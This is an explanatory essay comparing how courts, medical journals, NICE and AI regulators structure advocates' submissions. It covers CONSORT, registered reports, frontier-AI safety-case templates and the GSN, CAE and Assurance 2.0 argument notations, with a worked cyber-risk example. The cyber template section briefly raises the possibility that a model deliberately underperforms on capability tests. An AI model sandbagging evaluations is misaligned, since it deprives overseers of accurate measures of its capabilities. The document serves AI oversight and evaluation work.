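Comparing courts is not much more reliable. The Eleventh Circuit hears far fewer arguments than the Seventh, but it also receives about twice as many appeals, and the two courts may receive different kinds of cases. A fair test would randomly assign oral argument among appeals that judges considered borderline.

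Selection also affects judges' estimates of how often oral argument changes their minds, because the estimates cover only cases the court chose to hear argued. If the rate is 15% in those cases, it would probably be lower in the cases the court screened out. But the American Academy of Appellate Lawyers reports that judges can't tell in advance which arguments will change their minds. If so, a screening panel will deny hearings in some cases where argument would have mattered, and nobody will know which ones.

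### The argument that hearings confirm what judges already think

Venter argues that judges often use a hearing to defend a conclusion they have already reached. She listened to 100 Seventh Circuit arguments from 2007 to 2014 that involved at least one of three judges known for asking many questions. She counted the questions to each side and, with two research assistants, rated them as hostile, neutral or friendly.

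The side that faced more questions lost in 90% of the cases. Judge Richard Posner asked the losing side an average of 11.3 questions and the winning side 3.4. In an average case, the three judges each asked the losing side three or four hostile questions and the winning side none.

Venter attributes this pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. She cites an experiment by the psychologist Saul Kassin and colleagues, in which students played police interrogators. The researchers told one group that four in five suspects were guilty and another that one in five was. Each student then picked six questions from a list. The students who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, and were more likely to judge the suspect guilty afterwards.

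The hearings fit this account, but they fit a more favourable one equally well. Judges who have read the briefs carefully will often have a view, and sometimes a sound one. It is then fair to tell the side they disagree with what is wrong with its case and let it reply. This would also produce more and sharper questions for the side that goes on to lose. Bad answers could lead to further questions.

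Venter had no record of what the judges thought before each hearing, so she inferred it from their questions. She treated the roughly 10% of cases that went against the pattern as a sign of how often argument changed a judge's mind. The figure agrees with what many judges say about themselves, but her method would miss any judge who began with an open mind or hid a strong view behind polite questions.

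She also points to cases in which a poor performance did no harm. In 2012 commentators widely mocked the government's lawyer, Donald Verrilli, for his nervous defence of President Obama's health-care law before the Supreme Court and praised his opponent, Paul Clement, but Verrilli won. His win counts against the idea that style decides cases, though it also suggests that the hearing may not have mattered much.

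### The defence of live questioning

The American Academy of Appellate Lawyers argues for more hearings. It has about 300 members, mostly experienced appeal lawyers, who have a professional interest in that outcome. The Academy recommends that judges courteously press each lawyer on the main reasons they think the lawyer should lose, rather than listen silently to long speeches.

Judges who have misread a fact or a statute do not know it. If they decide from written submissions alone, the error may end up in the ruling. If they raise the point at oral argument, a lawyer or another judge can correct it. A brief can't do this reliably, because its author has to guess what the judges will misunderstand. The author also has little reason to dwell on the weak points of the case, whereas a judge can ask about them directly.

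Oral argument also makes the three judges consider the case at the same time. In some courts, one judge drafts a decision on an unargued appeal and sends it to the other two in turn. The Academy worries that a busy second judge will approve a trusted colleague's draft without examining the case closely, and that the third, seeing two votes, will be even more likely to do so. This benefit of argument comes from bringing the judges together and has little to do with the advocates' skill.

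Members of the Academy later discussed the report with judges from eight circuits. Martin and Freeman list the judges' reasons for holding few hearings, including workload, the cost to the parties and the belief that briefs usually tell the court what it needs. The Academy accepts that argument rarely changes the result but considers this the wrong measure, because a hearing can sharpen the court's reasoning and lets the parties and the public see that the judges have studied the case. These benefits matter to a court, which depends on public confidence, but they are weaker reasons for a hearing if the only aim is to reach the right answer.

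### Questions in writing

Venter proposes keeping the judges' questions but dropping most of the hearings. The court would email its questions to the lawyers, who would have a short time to answer in writing. Judges could then read the replies when rested, rather than after eight other cases, and would be less likely to get annoyed with the person answering.

One of her examples shows why this might produce better answers. In a Seventh Circuit asylum case, the judges asked a lawyer to suggest a general test for persecution. The lawyer had prepared to argue about sexual assault and had none to offer. With a few days' notice, she might have written something useful.

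Written questions leave the reviewer in control of the subject while removing the advocate's voice and manner, along with the advantage of a quick wit, which has no bearing on who is right. But they are slower. A judge who gets an evasive reply in court can ask again within seconds and change the question in light of the answer. By email, each attempt takes days, and the lawyer has time to draft a more careful evasion. An outside assessor choosing between a call with an AI developer and a list of written questions faces the same trade-off.

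Courts can combine written and oral argument. Some send lawyers a "focus letter" before the hearing, which names the issues the judges want to discuss. The judges who spoke to the Academy broadly agreed that these letters make oral argument more useful. The lawyer has time to check the record and prepare a proper answer, and the judges can still question the lawyer about it in person.

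## Templates, required headings and checklists

Like a focus letter, a template tells advocates what to address, but it applies to every submission instead of a single case.

An AI developer that can organize its safety report however it likes might open with the tests that went well and never mention that its staff tested the model without a web browser, even though a browser could have made the model more capable. If the regulator's template has a heading for the tools the model had during testing, the developer must either disclose the missing browser or leave a gap that the reviewer can see. The template also sets the order of topics, so the developer can't bury this one late in the report. Since rival developers fill in the same heading, the reviewer can compare their answers.

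A developer can still write a misleading answer under the right heading. Much of the evidence on how authors respond to such forms comes from medical journals.

### The CONSORT checklist

In a randomized trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance and compare the results. Published reports often left out details that readers needed to judge the trials, so a group of researchers and editors created the CONSORT checklist (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) in 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items and a diagram of how participants moved through the trial.

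One long-standing checklist item is allocation concealment, which keeps the people enrolling patients from finding out which treatment the next patient will get. A doctor who knew might steer sicker patients away from the new drug and make it look better than it is. A report can read smoothly without mentioning concealment, and a busy reader may not notice the omission.

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than other journals on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. Trials in the endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment adequately. None of the evaluations was a randomized experiment, and journals that endorse CONSORT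 may have had stricter editors to begin with.

Reporting has improved over time but still has large gaps. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to check 21,041 reports. On average, the reports covered 27% of the items before 1990, 34% in the 1990s and 57% after 2010. Only 16% of all the reports described how the researchers concealed allocation, and 2% explained where to find the trial's protocol (its detailed plan). These figures are approximate, because human reviewers judged only 81% of a sample of the model's assessments fully correct.

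### Whether anyone checks the form

Some journals require authors to submit a checklist showing where the paper covers each item. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) compared submitted CONSORT checklists with the published papers for 12 randomly chosen trials. Six of the trials needed a specialized version of the checklist, and none of their authors had used it. Of the six papers with the right checklist, only one fully matched it on six core items.

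In one mismatch, the authors had marked allocation concealment as reported, but their paper explained only that they made a card for each possible order of the test conditions and picked one blindly for each participant. It did not explain how they kept the assignments hidden. Blanco and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of a completed checklist may falsely reassure editors. Their sample was tiny, but it came from journals that published the checklists.

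Researchers have also run randomized experiments on ways to get authors to follow the guidelines. In *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial report*, Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015) gave each of 41 students a real trial's protocol and four hours to write the methods section of a paper based on it. Each student wrote three of the section's six parts with reminders and examples above the text box, and the other three without them.

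Two experiments tested a checklist or a template on authors writing up their own research. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues offered a customized checklist to authors revising papers for 46 journals (*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, 2016). Early in the writing process, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues gave authors a Word template that listed a reporting guideline's items under the usual headings of a research article (*There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, 2025).

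The fourth experiment, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), covered 24 manuscripts submitted to the journal *BMJ Open* with checklists. For half of them, a researcher who knew CONSORT well compared the checklist with the text and sent the authors specific requests for whatever was missing.

| What authors received | Completeness with it | Completeness without it |
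|---|---|---|
| Prompts while writing (students) | 7.1 out of 10 | 5.0 out of 10 |
| Customized checklist during revision | 51% of items | 47% of items |
| Word template early in writing | 57% of items | 50% of items |
| Requests from an expert who checked the paper | 7.0 out of 8 | 5.7 out of 8 |

The differences in the second and third rows were small enough to be due to chance. The third experiment could also easily have missed a moderate benefit, since only 37 of its 130 authors sent in a manuscript.

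The students responded well to prompts, but they had the protocol in front of them and no reason to hide its weaknesses. An AI developer is more like the authors in the other experiments, who were describing their own work. Those authors reported little more when given a form, but they added information when someone pointed out what was missing. A regulator who prescribes headings should therefore plan to pay people to check the answers. The expert at *BMJ Open* spent an average of 87 minutes per paper, and a safety report would take much longer.

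Some journal editors worry that reviewers who have to check a form will comment less on a paper's importance and novelty. The *BMJ Open* experiment avoided this by giving the checking to someone other than the usual reviewers.

### Registered reports

CONSORT applies to a paper that authors write after seeing their results, so they can fill in every item and still build the paper around whichever result looks best. In a registered report, as Chambers and Tzavella (2021) describe the format, a journal reviews a study's question, theory and methods, and accepts the paper before the researchers carry out the study. This prevents much of the problem, because reviewers can't favour an exciting result that doesn't exist yet, and the authors have already committed to a hypothesis and a way of testing it.

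Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly selected standard articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the registered reports.

Psychologists are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so the standard literature probably left out many failed studies or included analyses that researchers had adjusted until they worked. Scheel and colleagues think it plausible that registered reports have a lower rate because they reduce these problems. But researchers choose the format, and they may choose registered reports to test riskier ideas or repeat studies they already doubt. We therefore can't attribute the whole gap of 52 percentage points to the format.

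Later comparisons also found that registered reports supported their hypotheses less often than standard articles did. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two standard articles. In sport and exercise science, *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* gives support rates of 54% for registered reports and 79% for standard articles when it counts every hypothesis, although another of its comparisons was not statistically significant. Tim Errington, who co-led a study that linked registered reports to better research quality, warned in the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* that the format had not been randomly assigned.

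Researchers do not always follow the plans they register. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis of 92 published studies of electrical activity in the brain, only 15 of which fully followed their registered plans. The sample mixed registered reports with ordinary preregistrations, in which researchers post a plan that no journal has reviewed, so it doesn't show how often registered reports depart from their plans. Peter Clayson, who led the analysis, attributed the departures to time pressure rather than fraud.

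An AI developer could similarly agree on its tests and pass marks with a reviewer before testing a new model. This would stop the developer from dropping a test after a bad result. It would do less to stop the developer from choosing convenient tests, because staff who have worked with earlier models can often guess which tests the new one will fail.

### The NICE submission template

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on whether England's health service should pay for new drugs. The company selling a drug argues for it in a standard template, an independent academic group critiques the submission, and a committee then makes a recommendation.

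Near the start, the company fills in a table about the "decision problem". One column gives the scope NICE has already set, including the patients, the existing treatments for comparison and the outcomes that matter. The next column gives what the company's submission covers, and the last gives its reasons for any difference. A company that would rather compare its drug with a weak older treatment can do so, but it has to record the change beside NICE's choice and defend it. The template also requires companies to list the relevant trials and explain why they left any of them out of their economic model.

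CONSORT leaves the research question to the authors, whereas NICE sets the question and makes departures from it easy to find. The template's effect on NICE's decisions is hard to measure because all companies use it, leaving no obvious comparison group. NICE also relies on the academic group to check the answers, so even a clear improvement could be due to the group rather than the template.

### A template for cyber risk

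*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early template for arguing that an AI model is safe. The template covers only cyberattack risk, and only an "inability" argument, which holds that a model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. It uses the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation.

The developer starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it down in stages:

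1. **Types of attack.** The developer divides attacks into conventional ones, which it can test for, and novel ones, which it must watch for after release.
2. **Risk models.** For conventional attacks, the developer describes who might attack, how, and what their target would be. In the worked example, the model helps a person without security expertise find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
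3. **Proxy tasks.** The developer chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as exercises in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. It also sets the score that would indicate danger.
4. **Evaluation.** The developer reports the model's scores. It must also argue that its staff tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities and that the model did not deliberately underperform.

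Most stages of the template include a side-claim that the step is justified. For example, a low score on the exercises is reassuring only if they resemble real attacks, so the developer has to claim that they do and support the claim with experiments or expert opinion. A report without a template could give the score and leave readers to assume that the exercises are realistic.

The template also records defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine the argument if true. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders validate the choice of tasks. Another is that a hostile government might have better data for training the model to attack, and so make it more capable than the evaluators did.

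AI models have since become too capable for the argument. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood case for safety, and developers at the time mostly relied on it. By November 2026, AI models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). The developer of such a model would struggle to claim that the model could not help an attacker. The developer would have to argue that its safeguards work or that the model reliably behaves well, and the template sets out neither argument.

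Researchers have also questioned when a developer should write a safety case. Goemans and colleagues designed theirs for deciding whether to release a model. Feakins and colleagues, drawing on older safety-critical industries, describe a document that engineers start at the beginning of development and maintain until they retire the system. A company that starts the template only after finishing the model has less chance to change the design in response to what it finds.

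### The EU Code and California's SB 53

Governments have meanwhile begun to specify what developers' safety documents must contain. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Developers that sign it write a framework for managing risk across the company and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must include:

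- a description of the model and how it behaves;
- an account of how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the risks;
- any reports from outside evaluators;
- the reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable, with the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also became law in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards, their use of outside assessors, their security for unreleased models and how they manage risks from using models internally. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact some material, such as trade secrets,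 but must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as they safely can, so that readers at least know something is missing.

The EU report is closer to a safety case. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety framework is a plan for the whole company, whereas in a safety case the developer has to explain why following the plan makes a particular system safe enough. The EU Code requires that explanation. Under SB 53, a developer can publish its plan and its test results without arguing that the results justify the release.

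Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. They note that, as California implements the law, it still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. The law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, so a vague standard in California could spread.

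### Text written to satisfy the form

An advocate who knows the headings can write something that fits each one and tells the reviewer little. In the *BMJ Open* experiment, a sample request to authors asked them to specify who was unaware of the treatment, instead of only calling the trial "double-blind". That label can pass for an answer without showing whether it was the patients, the doctors or the people measuring the results who didn't know which treatment was given.

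A badly worded checklist item can also encourage omissions. The older CONSORT item on blinding began with "If done". In their 2018 comparison of checklists and papers, Blanco and colleagues suggested deleting the phrase because they thought it might lead researchers to skip the item when reporting unblinded trials.

Headings also don't control the tone of what authors write beneath them. *Spin* is wording that makes a result look better than it is. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 trials whose main result was not statistically significant and found spin in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts. Spin can influence experts. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* describes a randomized experiment in which cancer researchers rated a treatment as more beneficial when the abstract contained spin, even though they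 also rated the trial as less rigorous.

Reviewers could use AI to check forms more cheaply, but the results may depend on which model they use. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, three AI models gave the same 20 trial reports average scores of 81%, 64% and 55%. If a regulator set a pass mark of 60%, the choice of model could decide whether a typical report passed.

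### Hazards missing from the template

A template can cover only the hazards its writers thought of, and once every heading has an entry, the developer and the reviewer may both stop looking for others. This danger is greater for AI than for drug trials, because a general-purpose model can do many things its developer never planned.

Defenders of templates reply that templates can be revised. The 2025 version of CONSORT added seven items, including one on how researchers assessed a treatment's harms, which a separate extension had previously covered. But the revision took more than five years, from January 2020 to April 2025, and included a survey of 317 people and a meeting of 30 experts. The previous version was 15 years old by then. By contrast, the cyber template's central argument became hard to use for the leading models in about two years.

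Goemans and colleagues deal with this partly by making each safety case open to revision. The developer attaches a procedure for updating the case if monitoring reveals a new kind of attack, and another for taking the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could come faster than the developer can respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that has let the public download the model can't recall the copies.

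A template can also include open questions. Developers that sign the EU Code must consider four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. Developers using the cyber template also have to justify the claim that they have identified the relevant risk models, for instance by citing outside experts.

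Open-ended questions give the advocate more freedom, however, and a vague answer is harder to fault than a missing number. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. Their template assumes, without evidence, that it covers all the main reasons why a test might underestimate a model. To challenge such an assumption, a reviewer has to think of a reason that the developer missed and that the completed form therefore won't include.

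## How Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Arguments-Evidence work

A template can make a developer report its test results, but the developer can still write several pages of smooth prose about why those results mean the model is safe. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) also restrict that reasoning. The writer puts each claim in its own box and draws arrows from it to the claims and evidence that support it.

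### Toulmin, York and Adelard

Both notations resemble a model of argument that the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in *The Uses of Argument* in 1958. Suppose someone argues that a bridge can carry a 30-tonne lorry because a 40-tonne lorry crossed it last week. In Toulmin's terms, the first statement is the claim and the second gives the grounds. The warrant, which connects them, is the assumption that a bridge that has carried a heavy lorry can carry a lighter one. Backing is whatever supports the warrant, such as engineering knowledge about how bridges fail. A qualifier, such as "probably", limits the claim, and a rebuttal names an exception, such as a flood that has damaged the bridge since. Macmillan's textbook guide *Identifying elements of an argument* points out that people often leave the warrant unstated. A reader who never sees the warrant is unlikely to question it.

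Researchers at the University of York created GSN in the early 1990s, drawing on Toulmin and on methods for turning a system's goals into engineering requirements. Tim Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis at York set out a six-step method for building the diagrams. Engineers and academics later agreed on a common definition. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers, published the current version in 2021 as *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3*.

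CAE comes from Adelard, a London safety consultancy whose early work included software for nuclear plants. Its founders developed their ideas somewhat independently of Toulmin. Adelard published a manual on safety cases in 1998.

### The elements of GSN

| Element | Shape | What the writer puts in it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim, written as a sentence that is true or false |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A short description of how the goals below support the goal above |
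| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence, such as a test report |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | A definition or document that readers need to interpret a goal or strategy |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the writer deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for including or wording a goal, or for choosing a strategy |
| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a hollow diamond beneath | A claim that the writer has knowingly left without support |

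Two kinds of arrow connect these elements. An arrow with a solid head means "supported by". It can run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution. An arrow from a strategy can run only to a goal, so a strategy can't rest directly on evidence. An arrow with a hollow head means "in context of" and connects a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

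A writer who draws arrows from one goal to two others asserts that the two lower goals, if true, are enough to establish the upper one. A strategy only explains that step, and SCSC advises that a reader should be able to delete every strategy without breaking the argument. A context or assumption applies to everything below the element it is attached to, but a justification applies only to that element.

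The standard also regulates wording. A goal must be a full sentence and a solution must be a noun phrase, such as "fault analysis for hazard 1", so a writer can't include a claim with the evidence. The standard's guidance warns against the "essay in the box", a long summary that packs several claims into one element. It lists words, including "appropriate", "effective" and "normal", that writers should define in terms a reader can verify.

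The standard calls another common error a "leap of faith". In its example, the top goal is that a factory press is acceptably safe to operate, and the only goal beneath it is that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. A reader can't see why a cage should be enough. The corrected version adds a strategy of addressing every identified hazard, and a goal that the press has adequate protection against trapping the operator's hands in the drive machinery. The cage now supports a claim about one hazard, and a reader will ask about the others.

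### A persuasive paragraph in GSN

Imagine that a developer writes the following about a small model called M. (The leading models are now too capable for anyone to write it about them honestly.)

> Our world-class security team put M through the toughest cyber tests in the company's history. In 40 demanding exercises it did not complete a single attack, and our most experienced experts came away reassured. M can explain well-known attack techniques, but our researchers checked its answers and found nothing that isn't already in published sources. It is clear that M simply cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack.

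To convert prose into GSN, SCSC suggests highlighting the claims, evidence and assumptions in the text, working out how they connect, and then drawing and evaluating the result. Here is one possible conversion, with indentation in place of arrows:

- G1 (goal): M cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack.
  - C1 (context): A serious cyberattack is one that causes at least $1 billion of damage.
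  - S1 (strategy): Argument by the ways in which M could help an attacker.
    - A1 (assumption): M could help only by carrying out an attack or by explaining how to do it.
    - G2 (goal): M cannot carry out a serious cyberattack.
      - S2 (strategy): Argument by M's results in test exercises.
        - A2 (assumption): A model that could carry out a serious cyberattack would complete at least one of the exercises.
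        - G3 (goal): M completed none of the 40 exercises.
          - Sn1 (solution): Report on the 40 exercises.
    - G4 (goal): M's explanations do not help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack.
      - G5 (goal): M's explanations contain only published information.
        - Sn2 (solution): Comparison of M's answers with published sources.
      - G6 (undeveloped goal): M does not make published information easier to use in an attack.

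Several of the paragraph's phrases do not belong in the diagram. "It is clear that" and "simply" add nothing to G1. "World-class", "toughest" and "demanding" praise the tests without supporting any particular claim. The testers' skill could still matter, since a reviewer has more reason to trust evidence from competent people, but the developer would have to add a goal, such as "The testers were qualified to design the exercises", and cite their qualifications. The experts' reassurance could count as evidence only if the developer produced a record of what they had examined and concluded.

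The diagram keeps the word "serious" but defines it, so a reviewer can object that an attack causing $900 million of damage should count too. Readers of the paragraph could each imagine a different threshold.

The main hidden assumption is A2, which might be false if the exercises were harder than a real attack, or if the testers gave M an hour for a task that an attacker would let it work on for weeks. A1 was hidden too, and it is probably false, because M might also help by finding a weakness for a person to exploit or by writing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords.

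The paragraph's weakest inference is from "nothing that isn't already in published sources" to "cannot help". An attacker might need months to find the right passages in a library and adapt them to a particular target, while M might do it in minutes. The argument therefore needs G6 as well as G5, but the paragraph gives no support for G6. The hollow diamond marks this gap for the reviewer.

GSN can represent A2 and G6, but its rules do not require the developer to include them. A diagram with only G5 beneath G4 would also satisfy the rules. The conversion exposed these gaps because the person doing it was looking for them, and a developer converting its own paragraph has less reason to look.

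### The same step in CAE

Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines only three basic elements. A claim is a statement that someone can assess as true or false, an argument describes how a claim is supported, and evidence is a reference to the material that supports a claim or an argument. Definitions and scope go in the text attached to a claim, not in separate boxes.

The step from M's test results to its inability to carry out an attack could look like this:

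- Claim: M cannot carry out a serious cyberattack.
  - Argument: Because a model that could do so would complete at least one of the exercises.
    - Claim: M completed none of the 40 exercises.
      - Evidence: Report on the 40 exercises.

In the GSN version, S2 only names the approach, and the reason it should work is in a separate oval, A2. The CAE argument box can hold the reason too. One of Adelard's examples of an argument is "because wiring conforms to relevant electrical standards", which is a claim that could be false. A GSN reviewer would object to a strategy worded like that, because a claim inside a strategy can't have its own supporting goals and evidence. The CAE version is easier to read because the reason sits between the two claims it connects, but readers can more easily overlook that the reason also needs evidence.

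Adelard lets writers omit the argument box and link a claim directly to its support if the approach is straightforward or the intended audience understands it well. This reduces clutter, but it lets the advocate decide which inferences are obvious.

### Side-claims in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, a stricter method built on CAE, removes much of this discretion. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded Adelard, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, describe how it works in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024).

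In the original design, each step of an argument must be one of five types, which Bloomfield and Rushby call building blocks. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived the blocks from the structures of real cases:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as S1 does with the ways M could help.
- Substitution replaces a claim with a related one that is easier to establish.
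- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, for instance by defining "serious".
- Calculation works out a value from other values.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to the evidence for it.

A block usually includes a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the inference holds. It does much the same job as Toulmin's warrant, and some reviewers call it a side-warrant. For M's test results, the writer would need two blocks. The first uses the test report to support the claim that M completed none of the exercises. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the measured claim, because it only describes what the evidence is. The second block substitutes it for the useful claim, that M cannot carry out a serious attack:

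- Claim: M cannot carry out a serious cyberattack.
  - Subclaim: M completed none of the 40 exercises.
  - Side-claim: A model that could carry out a serious cyberattack would complete at least one of the exercises.

If the subclaim and side-claim are both true, the claim above them must be true. The developer can support the side-claim with its own evidence, for example by showing that models already known to be dangerous complete some of the exercises. Otherwise the developer has to mark the side-claim as an assumption.

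Side-claims also expose gaps between claims that all sound reassuring. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) discuss a hypothetical claim that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline. Three subclaims cover detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting down the model. Even if all three were true, the developer could miss the deadline by pausing between stages. The side-claim therefore states that the stages follow one another without delay, and a reviewer can ask how the developer knows this.

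In GSN, the optional equivalent is a black square on an arrow, which means that a separate argument explains why readers should have confidence in that link. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) attaches one to a list of hazardous situations, where the separate argument has to justify confidence that the list is complete.

Safety engineers disagree about whether every step in a safety argument should be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The GSN standard says that safety arguments are generally inductive, so true premises make the conclusion probable but not certain. It warns reviewers against "chasing an unattainable deductive argument". Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive. They argue that if the premises only strongly suggest the conclusion, either the reasoning is faulty or a premise is missing,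 and the gap may hide a safety flaw.

The developer is still uncertain about M under the stricter rule, but the uncertainty now attaches to a written sentence that the reader can dispute, rather than to the arrow, where a reader might not notice it. In a later report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a side-claim is logically just another premise, but they keep it separate because the conditions it states are often the main source of remaining doubt.

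They also recommend asking how well the evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One measure, which they attribute to Good, is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

where P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose that an incapable model is certain to fail all 40 exercises, and that a dangerous one would fail them all only 1% of the time. The ratio inside the brackets is then 100, and a reviewer who began 50% confident that M was incapable should become 99% confident. If the exercises are so badly designed that a dangerous model would fail them all half the time, the ratio is only 2 and the reviewer's confidence should rise to just 67%. The test report would give the same score in both cases.

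### Defeaters and the demand that no credible doubt remain

Assurance 2.0 also gives doubts a place in the diagram. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater, which in M's case might be:

- a rebutting defeater, which challenges a claim directly: an outside tester got M to carry out a serious attack;
- an undermining defeater, which challenges the evidence: a software fault made several exercises impossible to complete;
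- an undercutting defeater, which challenges an inference: the exercises were much harder than a real attack, so failing them shows little.

The GSN standard gives an example of an attack on an inference. A driver is travelling at 80 miles per hour, and so seems to be breaking the speed limit. The inference fails if the car is on a private road, even though the speed is correct. The third version of GSN added symbols for such challenges: a dashed arrow from the doubt to its target, and a cross over any element that the doubt defeats.

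Under Assurance 2.0, the developer can't leave a defeater unanswered in a finished case. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) allows the developer to either refute the defeater with its own argument and evidence, or record it as a residual risk and show that the risk is negligible. Keeping the refuted doubts visible also lets a later reviewer judge whether the answers were good enough.

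Bloomfield and Rushby call the required standard indefeasibility, a term from the philosophy of knowledge. The developer must have considered and answered objections so thoroughly that no credible doubt that could change the decision remains. Other doubts may remain. With this standard, developers and reviewers know when they can stop, but someone still has to decide which doubts are credible. If the developer alone decides, it can dismiss an awkward objection as far-fetched.

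Small doubts can also add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components, all of which had to be true. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 70%, assuming the components were independent (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70).

They used two formulas from Assurance 2.0 that Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend for general use. Both formulas treat every extra subclaim as another thing that could go wrong, so any large argument gets a low score. But a subclaim that supports the same conclusion in a different way, such as a second, independent test, should increase a reviewer's confidence. The 2025 report therefore uses different formulas depending on how the subclaims are related.

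### What the rules forbid and what they allow

| GSN forbids | GSN allows |
|---|---|
| A goal that supports itself through a loop | Two tests that rest on the same flawed data |
| More than one claim in a goal | A single false claim |
| A claim inside a solution | A test report that doesn't support the goal above it |
| A strategy that rests directly on evidence | A strategy that leaves out an important hazard |

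Software can check many of the rules on form. For example, a tool described in *Syntax in YAML* warns the writer when a goal has neither support nor a mark showing that it is undeveloped. In Assurance 2.0, the check for logical validity is also a check on structure. The diagram must be connected and have one claim at the top. Each branch must end in evidence, an assumption, a doubt the developer has accepted, or a sub-argument presented elsewhere.

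A ridiculous argument can pass such a check. The goal "M is safe" could rest on the goal "The sky is blue", which could rest on a photograph of the sky, and every arrow would be legal in GSN. A side-claim would have to read "If the sky is blue, M is safe". Any reviewer would reject that, but they would do so using their knowledge of the world, not the notation. SCSC says that using GSN "does not establish the truth of that argument".

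The rules also let a developer use persuasive wording inside a box. For example, a goal can read "The rigorously tested M cannot carry out a serious cyberattack." The guidance on vague words discourages this, but it is advice and not part of the definition of GSN.

The rules also can't reveal evidence that the developer left out. Suppose M took 60 exercises and completed three, and the developer wrote its report on 40 of the 57 that M failed. G3 would still be true, and the diagram would look the same. The GSN standard says that a good case can't be selective and that reviewers should consider whether missing facts would challenge the argument. It acknowledges that spotting such facts takes extensive knowledge of the field. Without the full test records, a reviewer of M would need enough experience to ask why there were only 40 exercises.

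Showing that a list of hazards is complete raises the same problem. In Assurance 2.0, a developer who breaks a claim down by hazard must add a side-claim that the list covers every hazard, alone and in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting this side-claim with evidence that engineers diligently used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. For an aircraft, such methods draw on decades of accidents and near misses, but M's developer could show only that it had followed a careful process.

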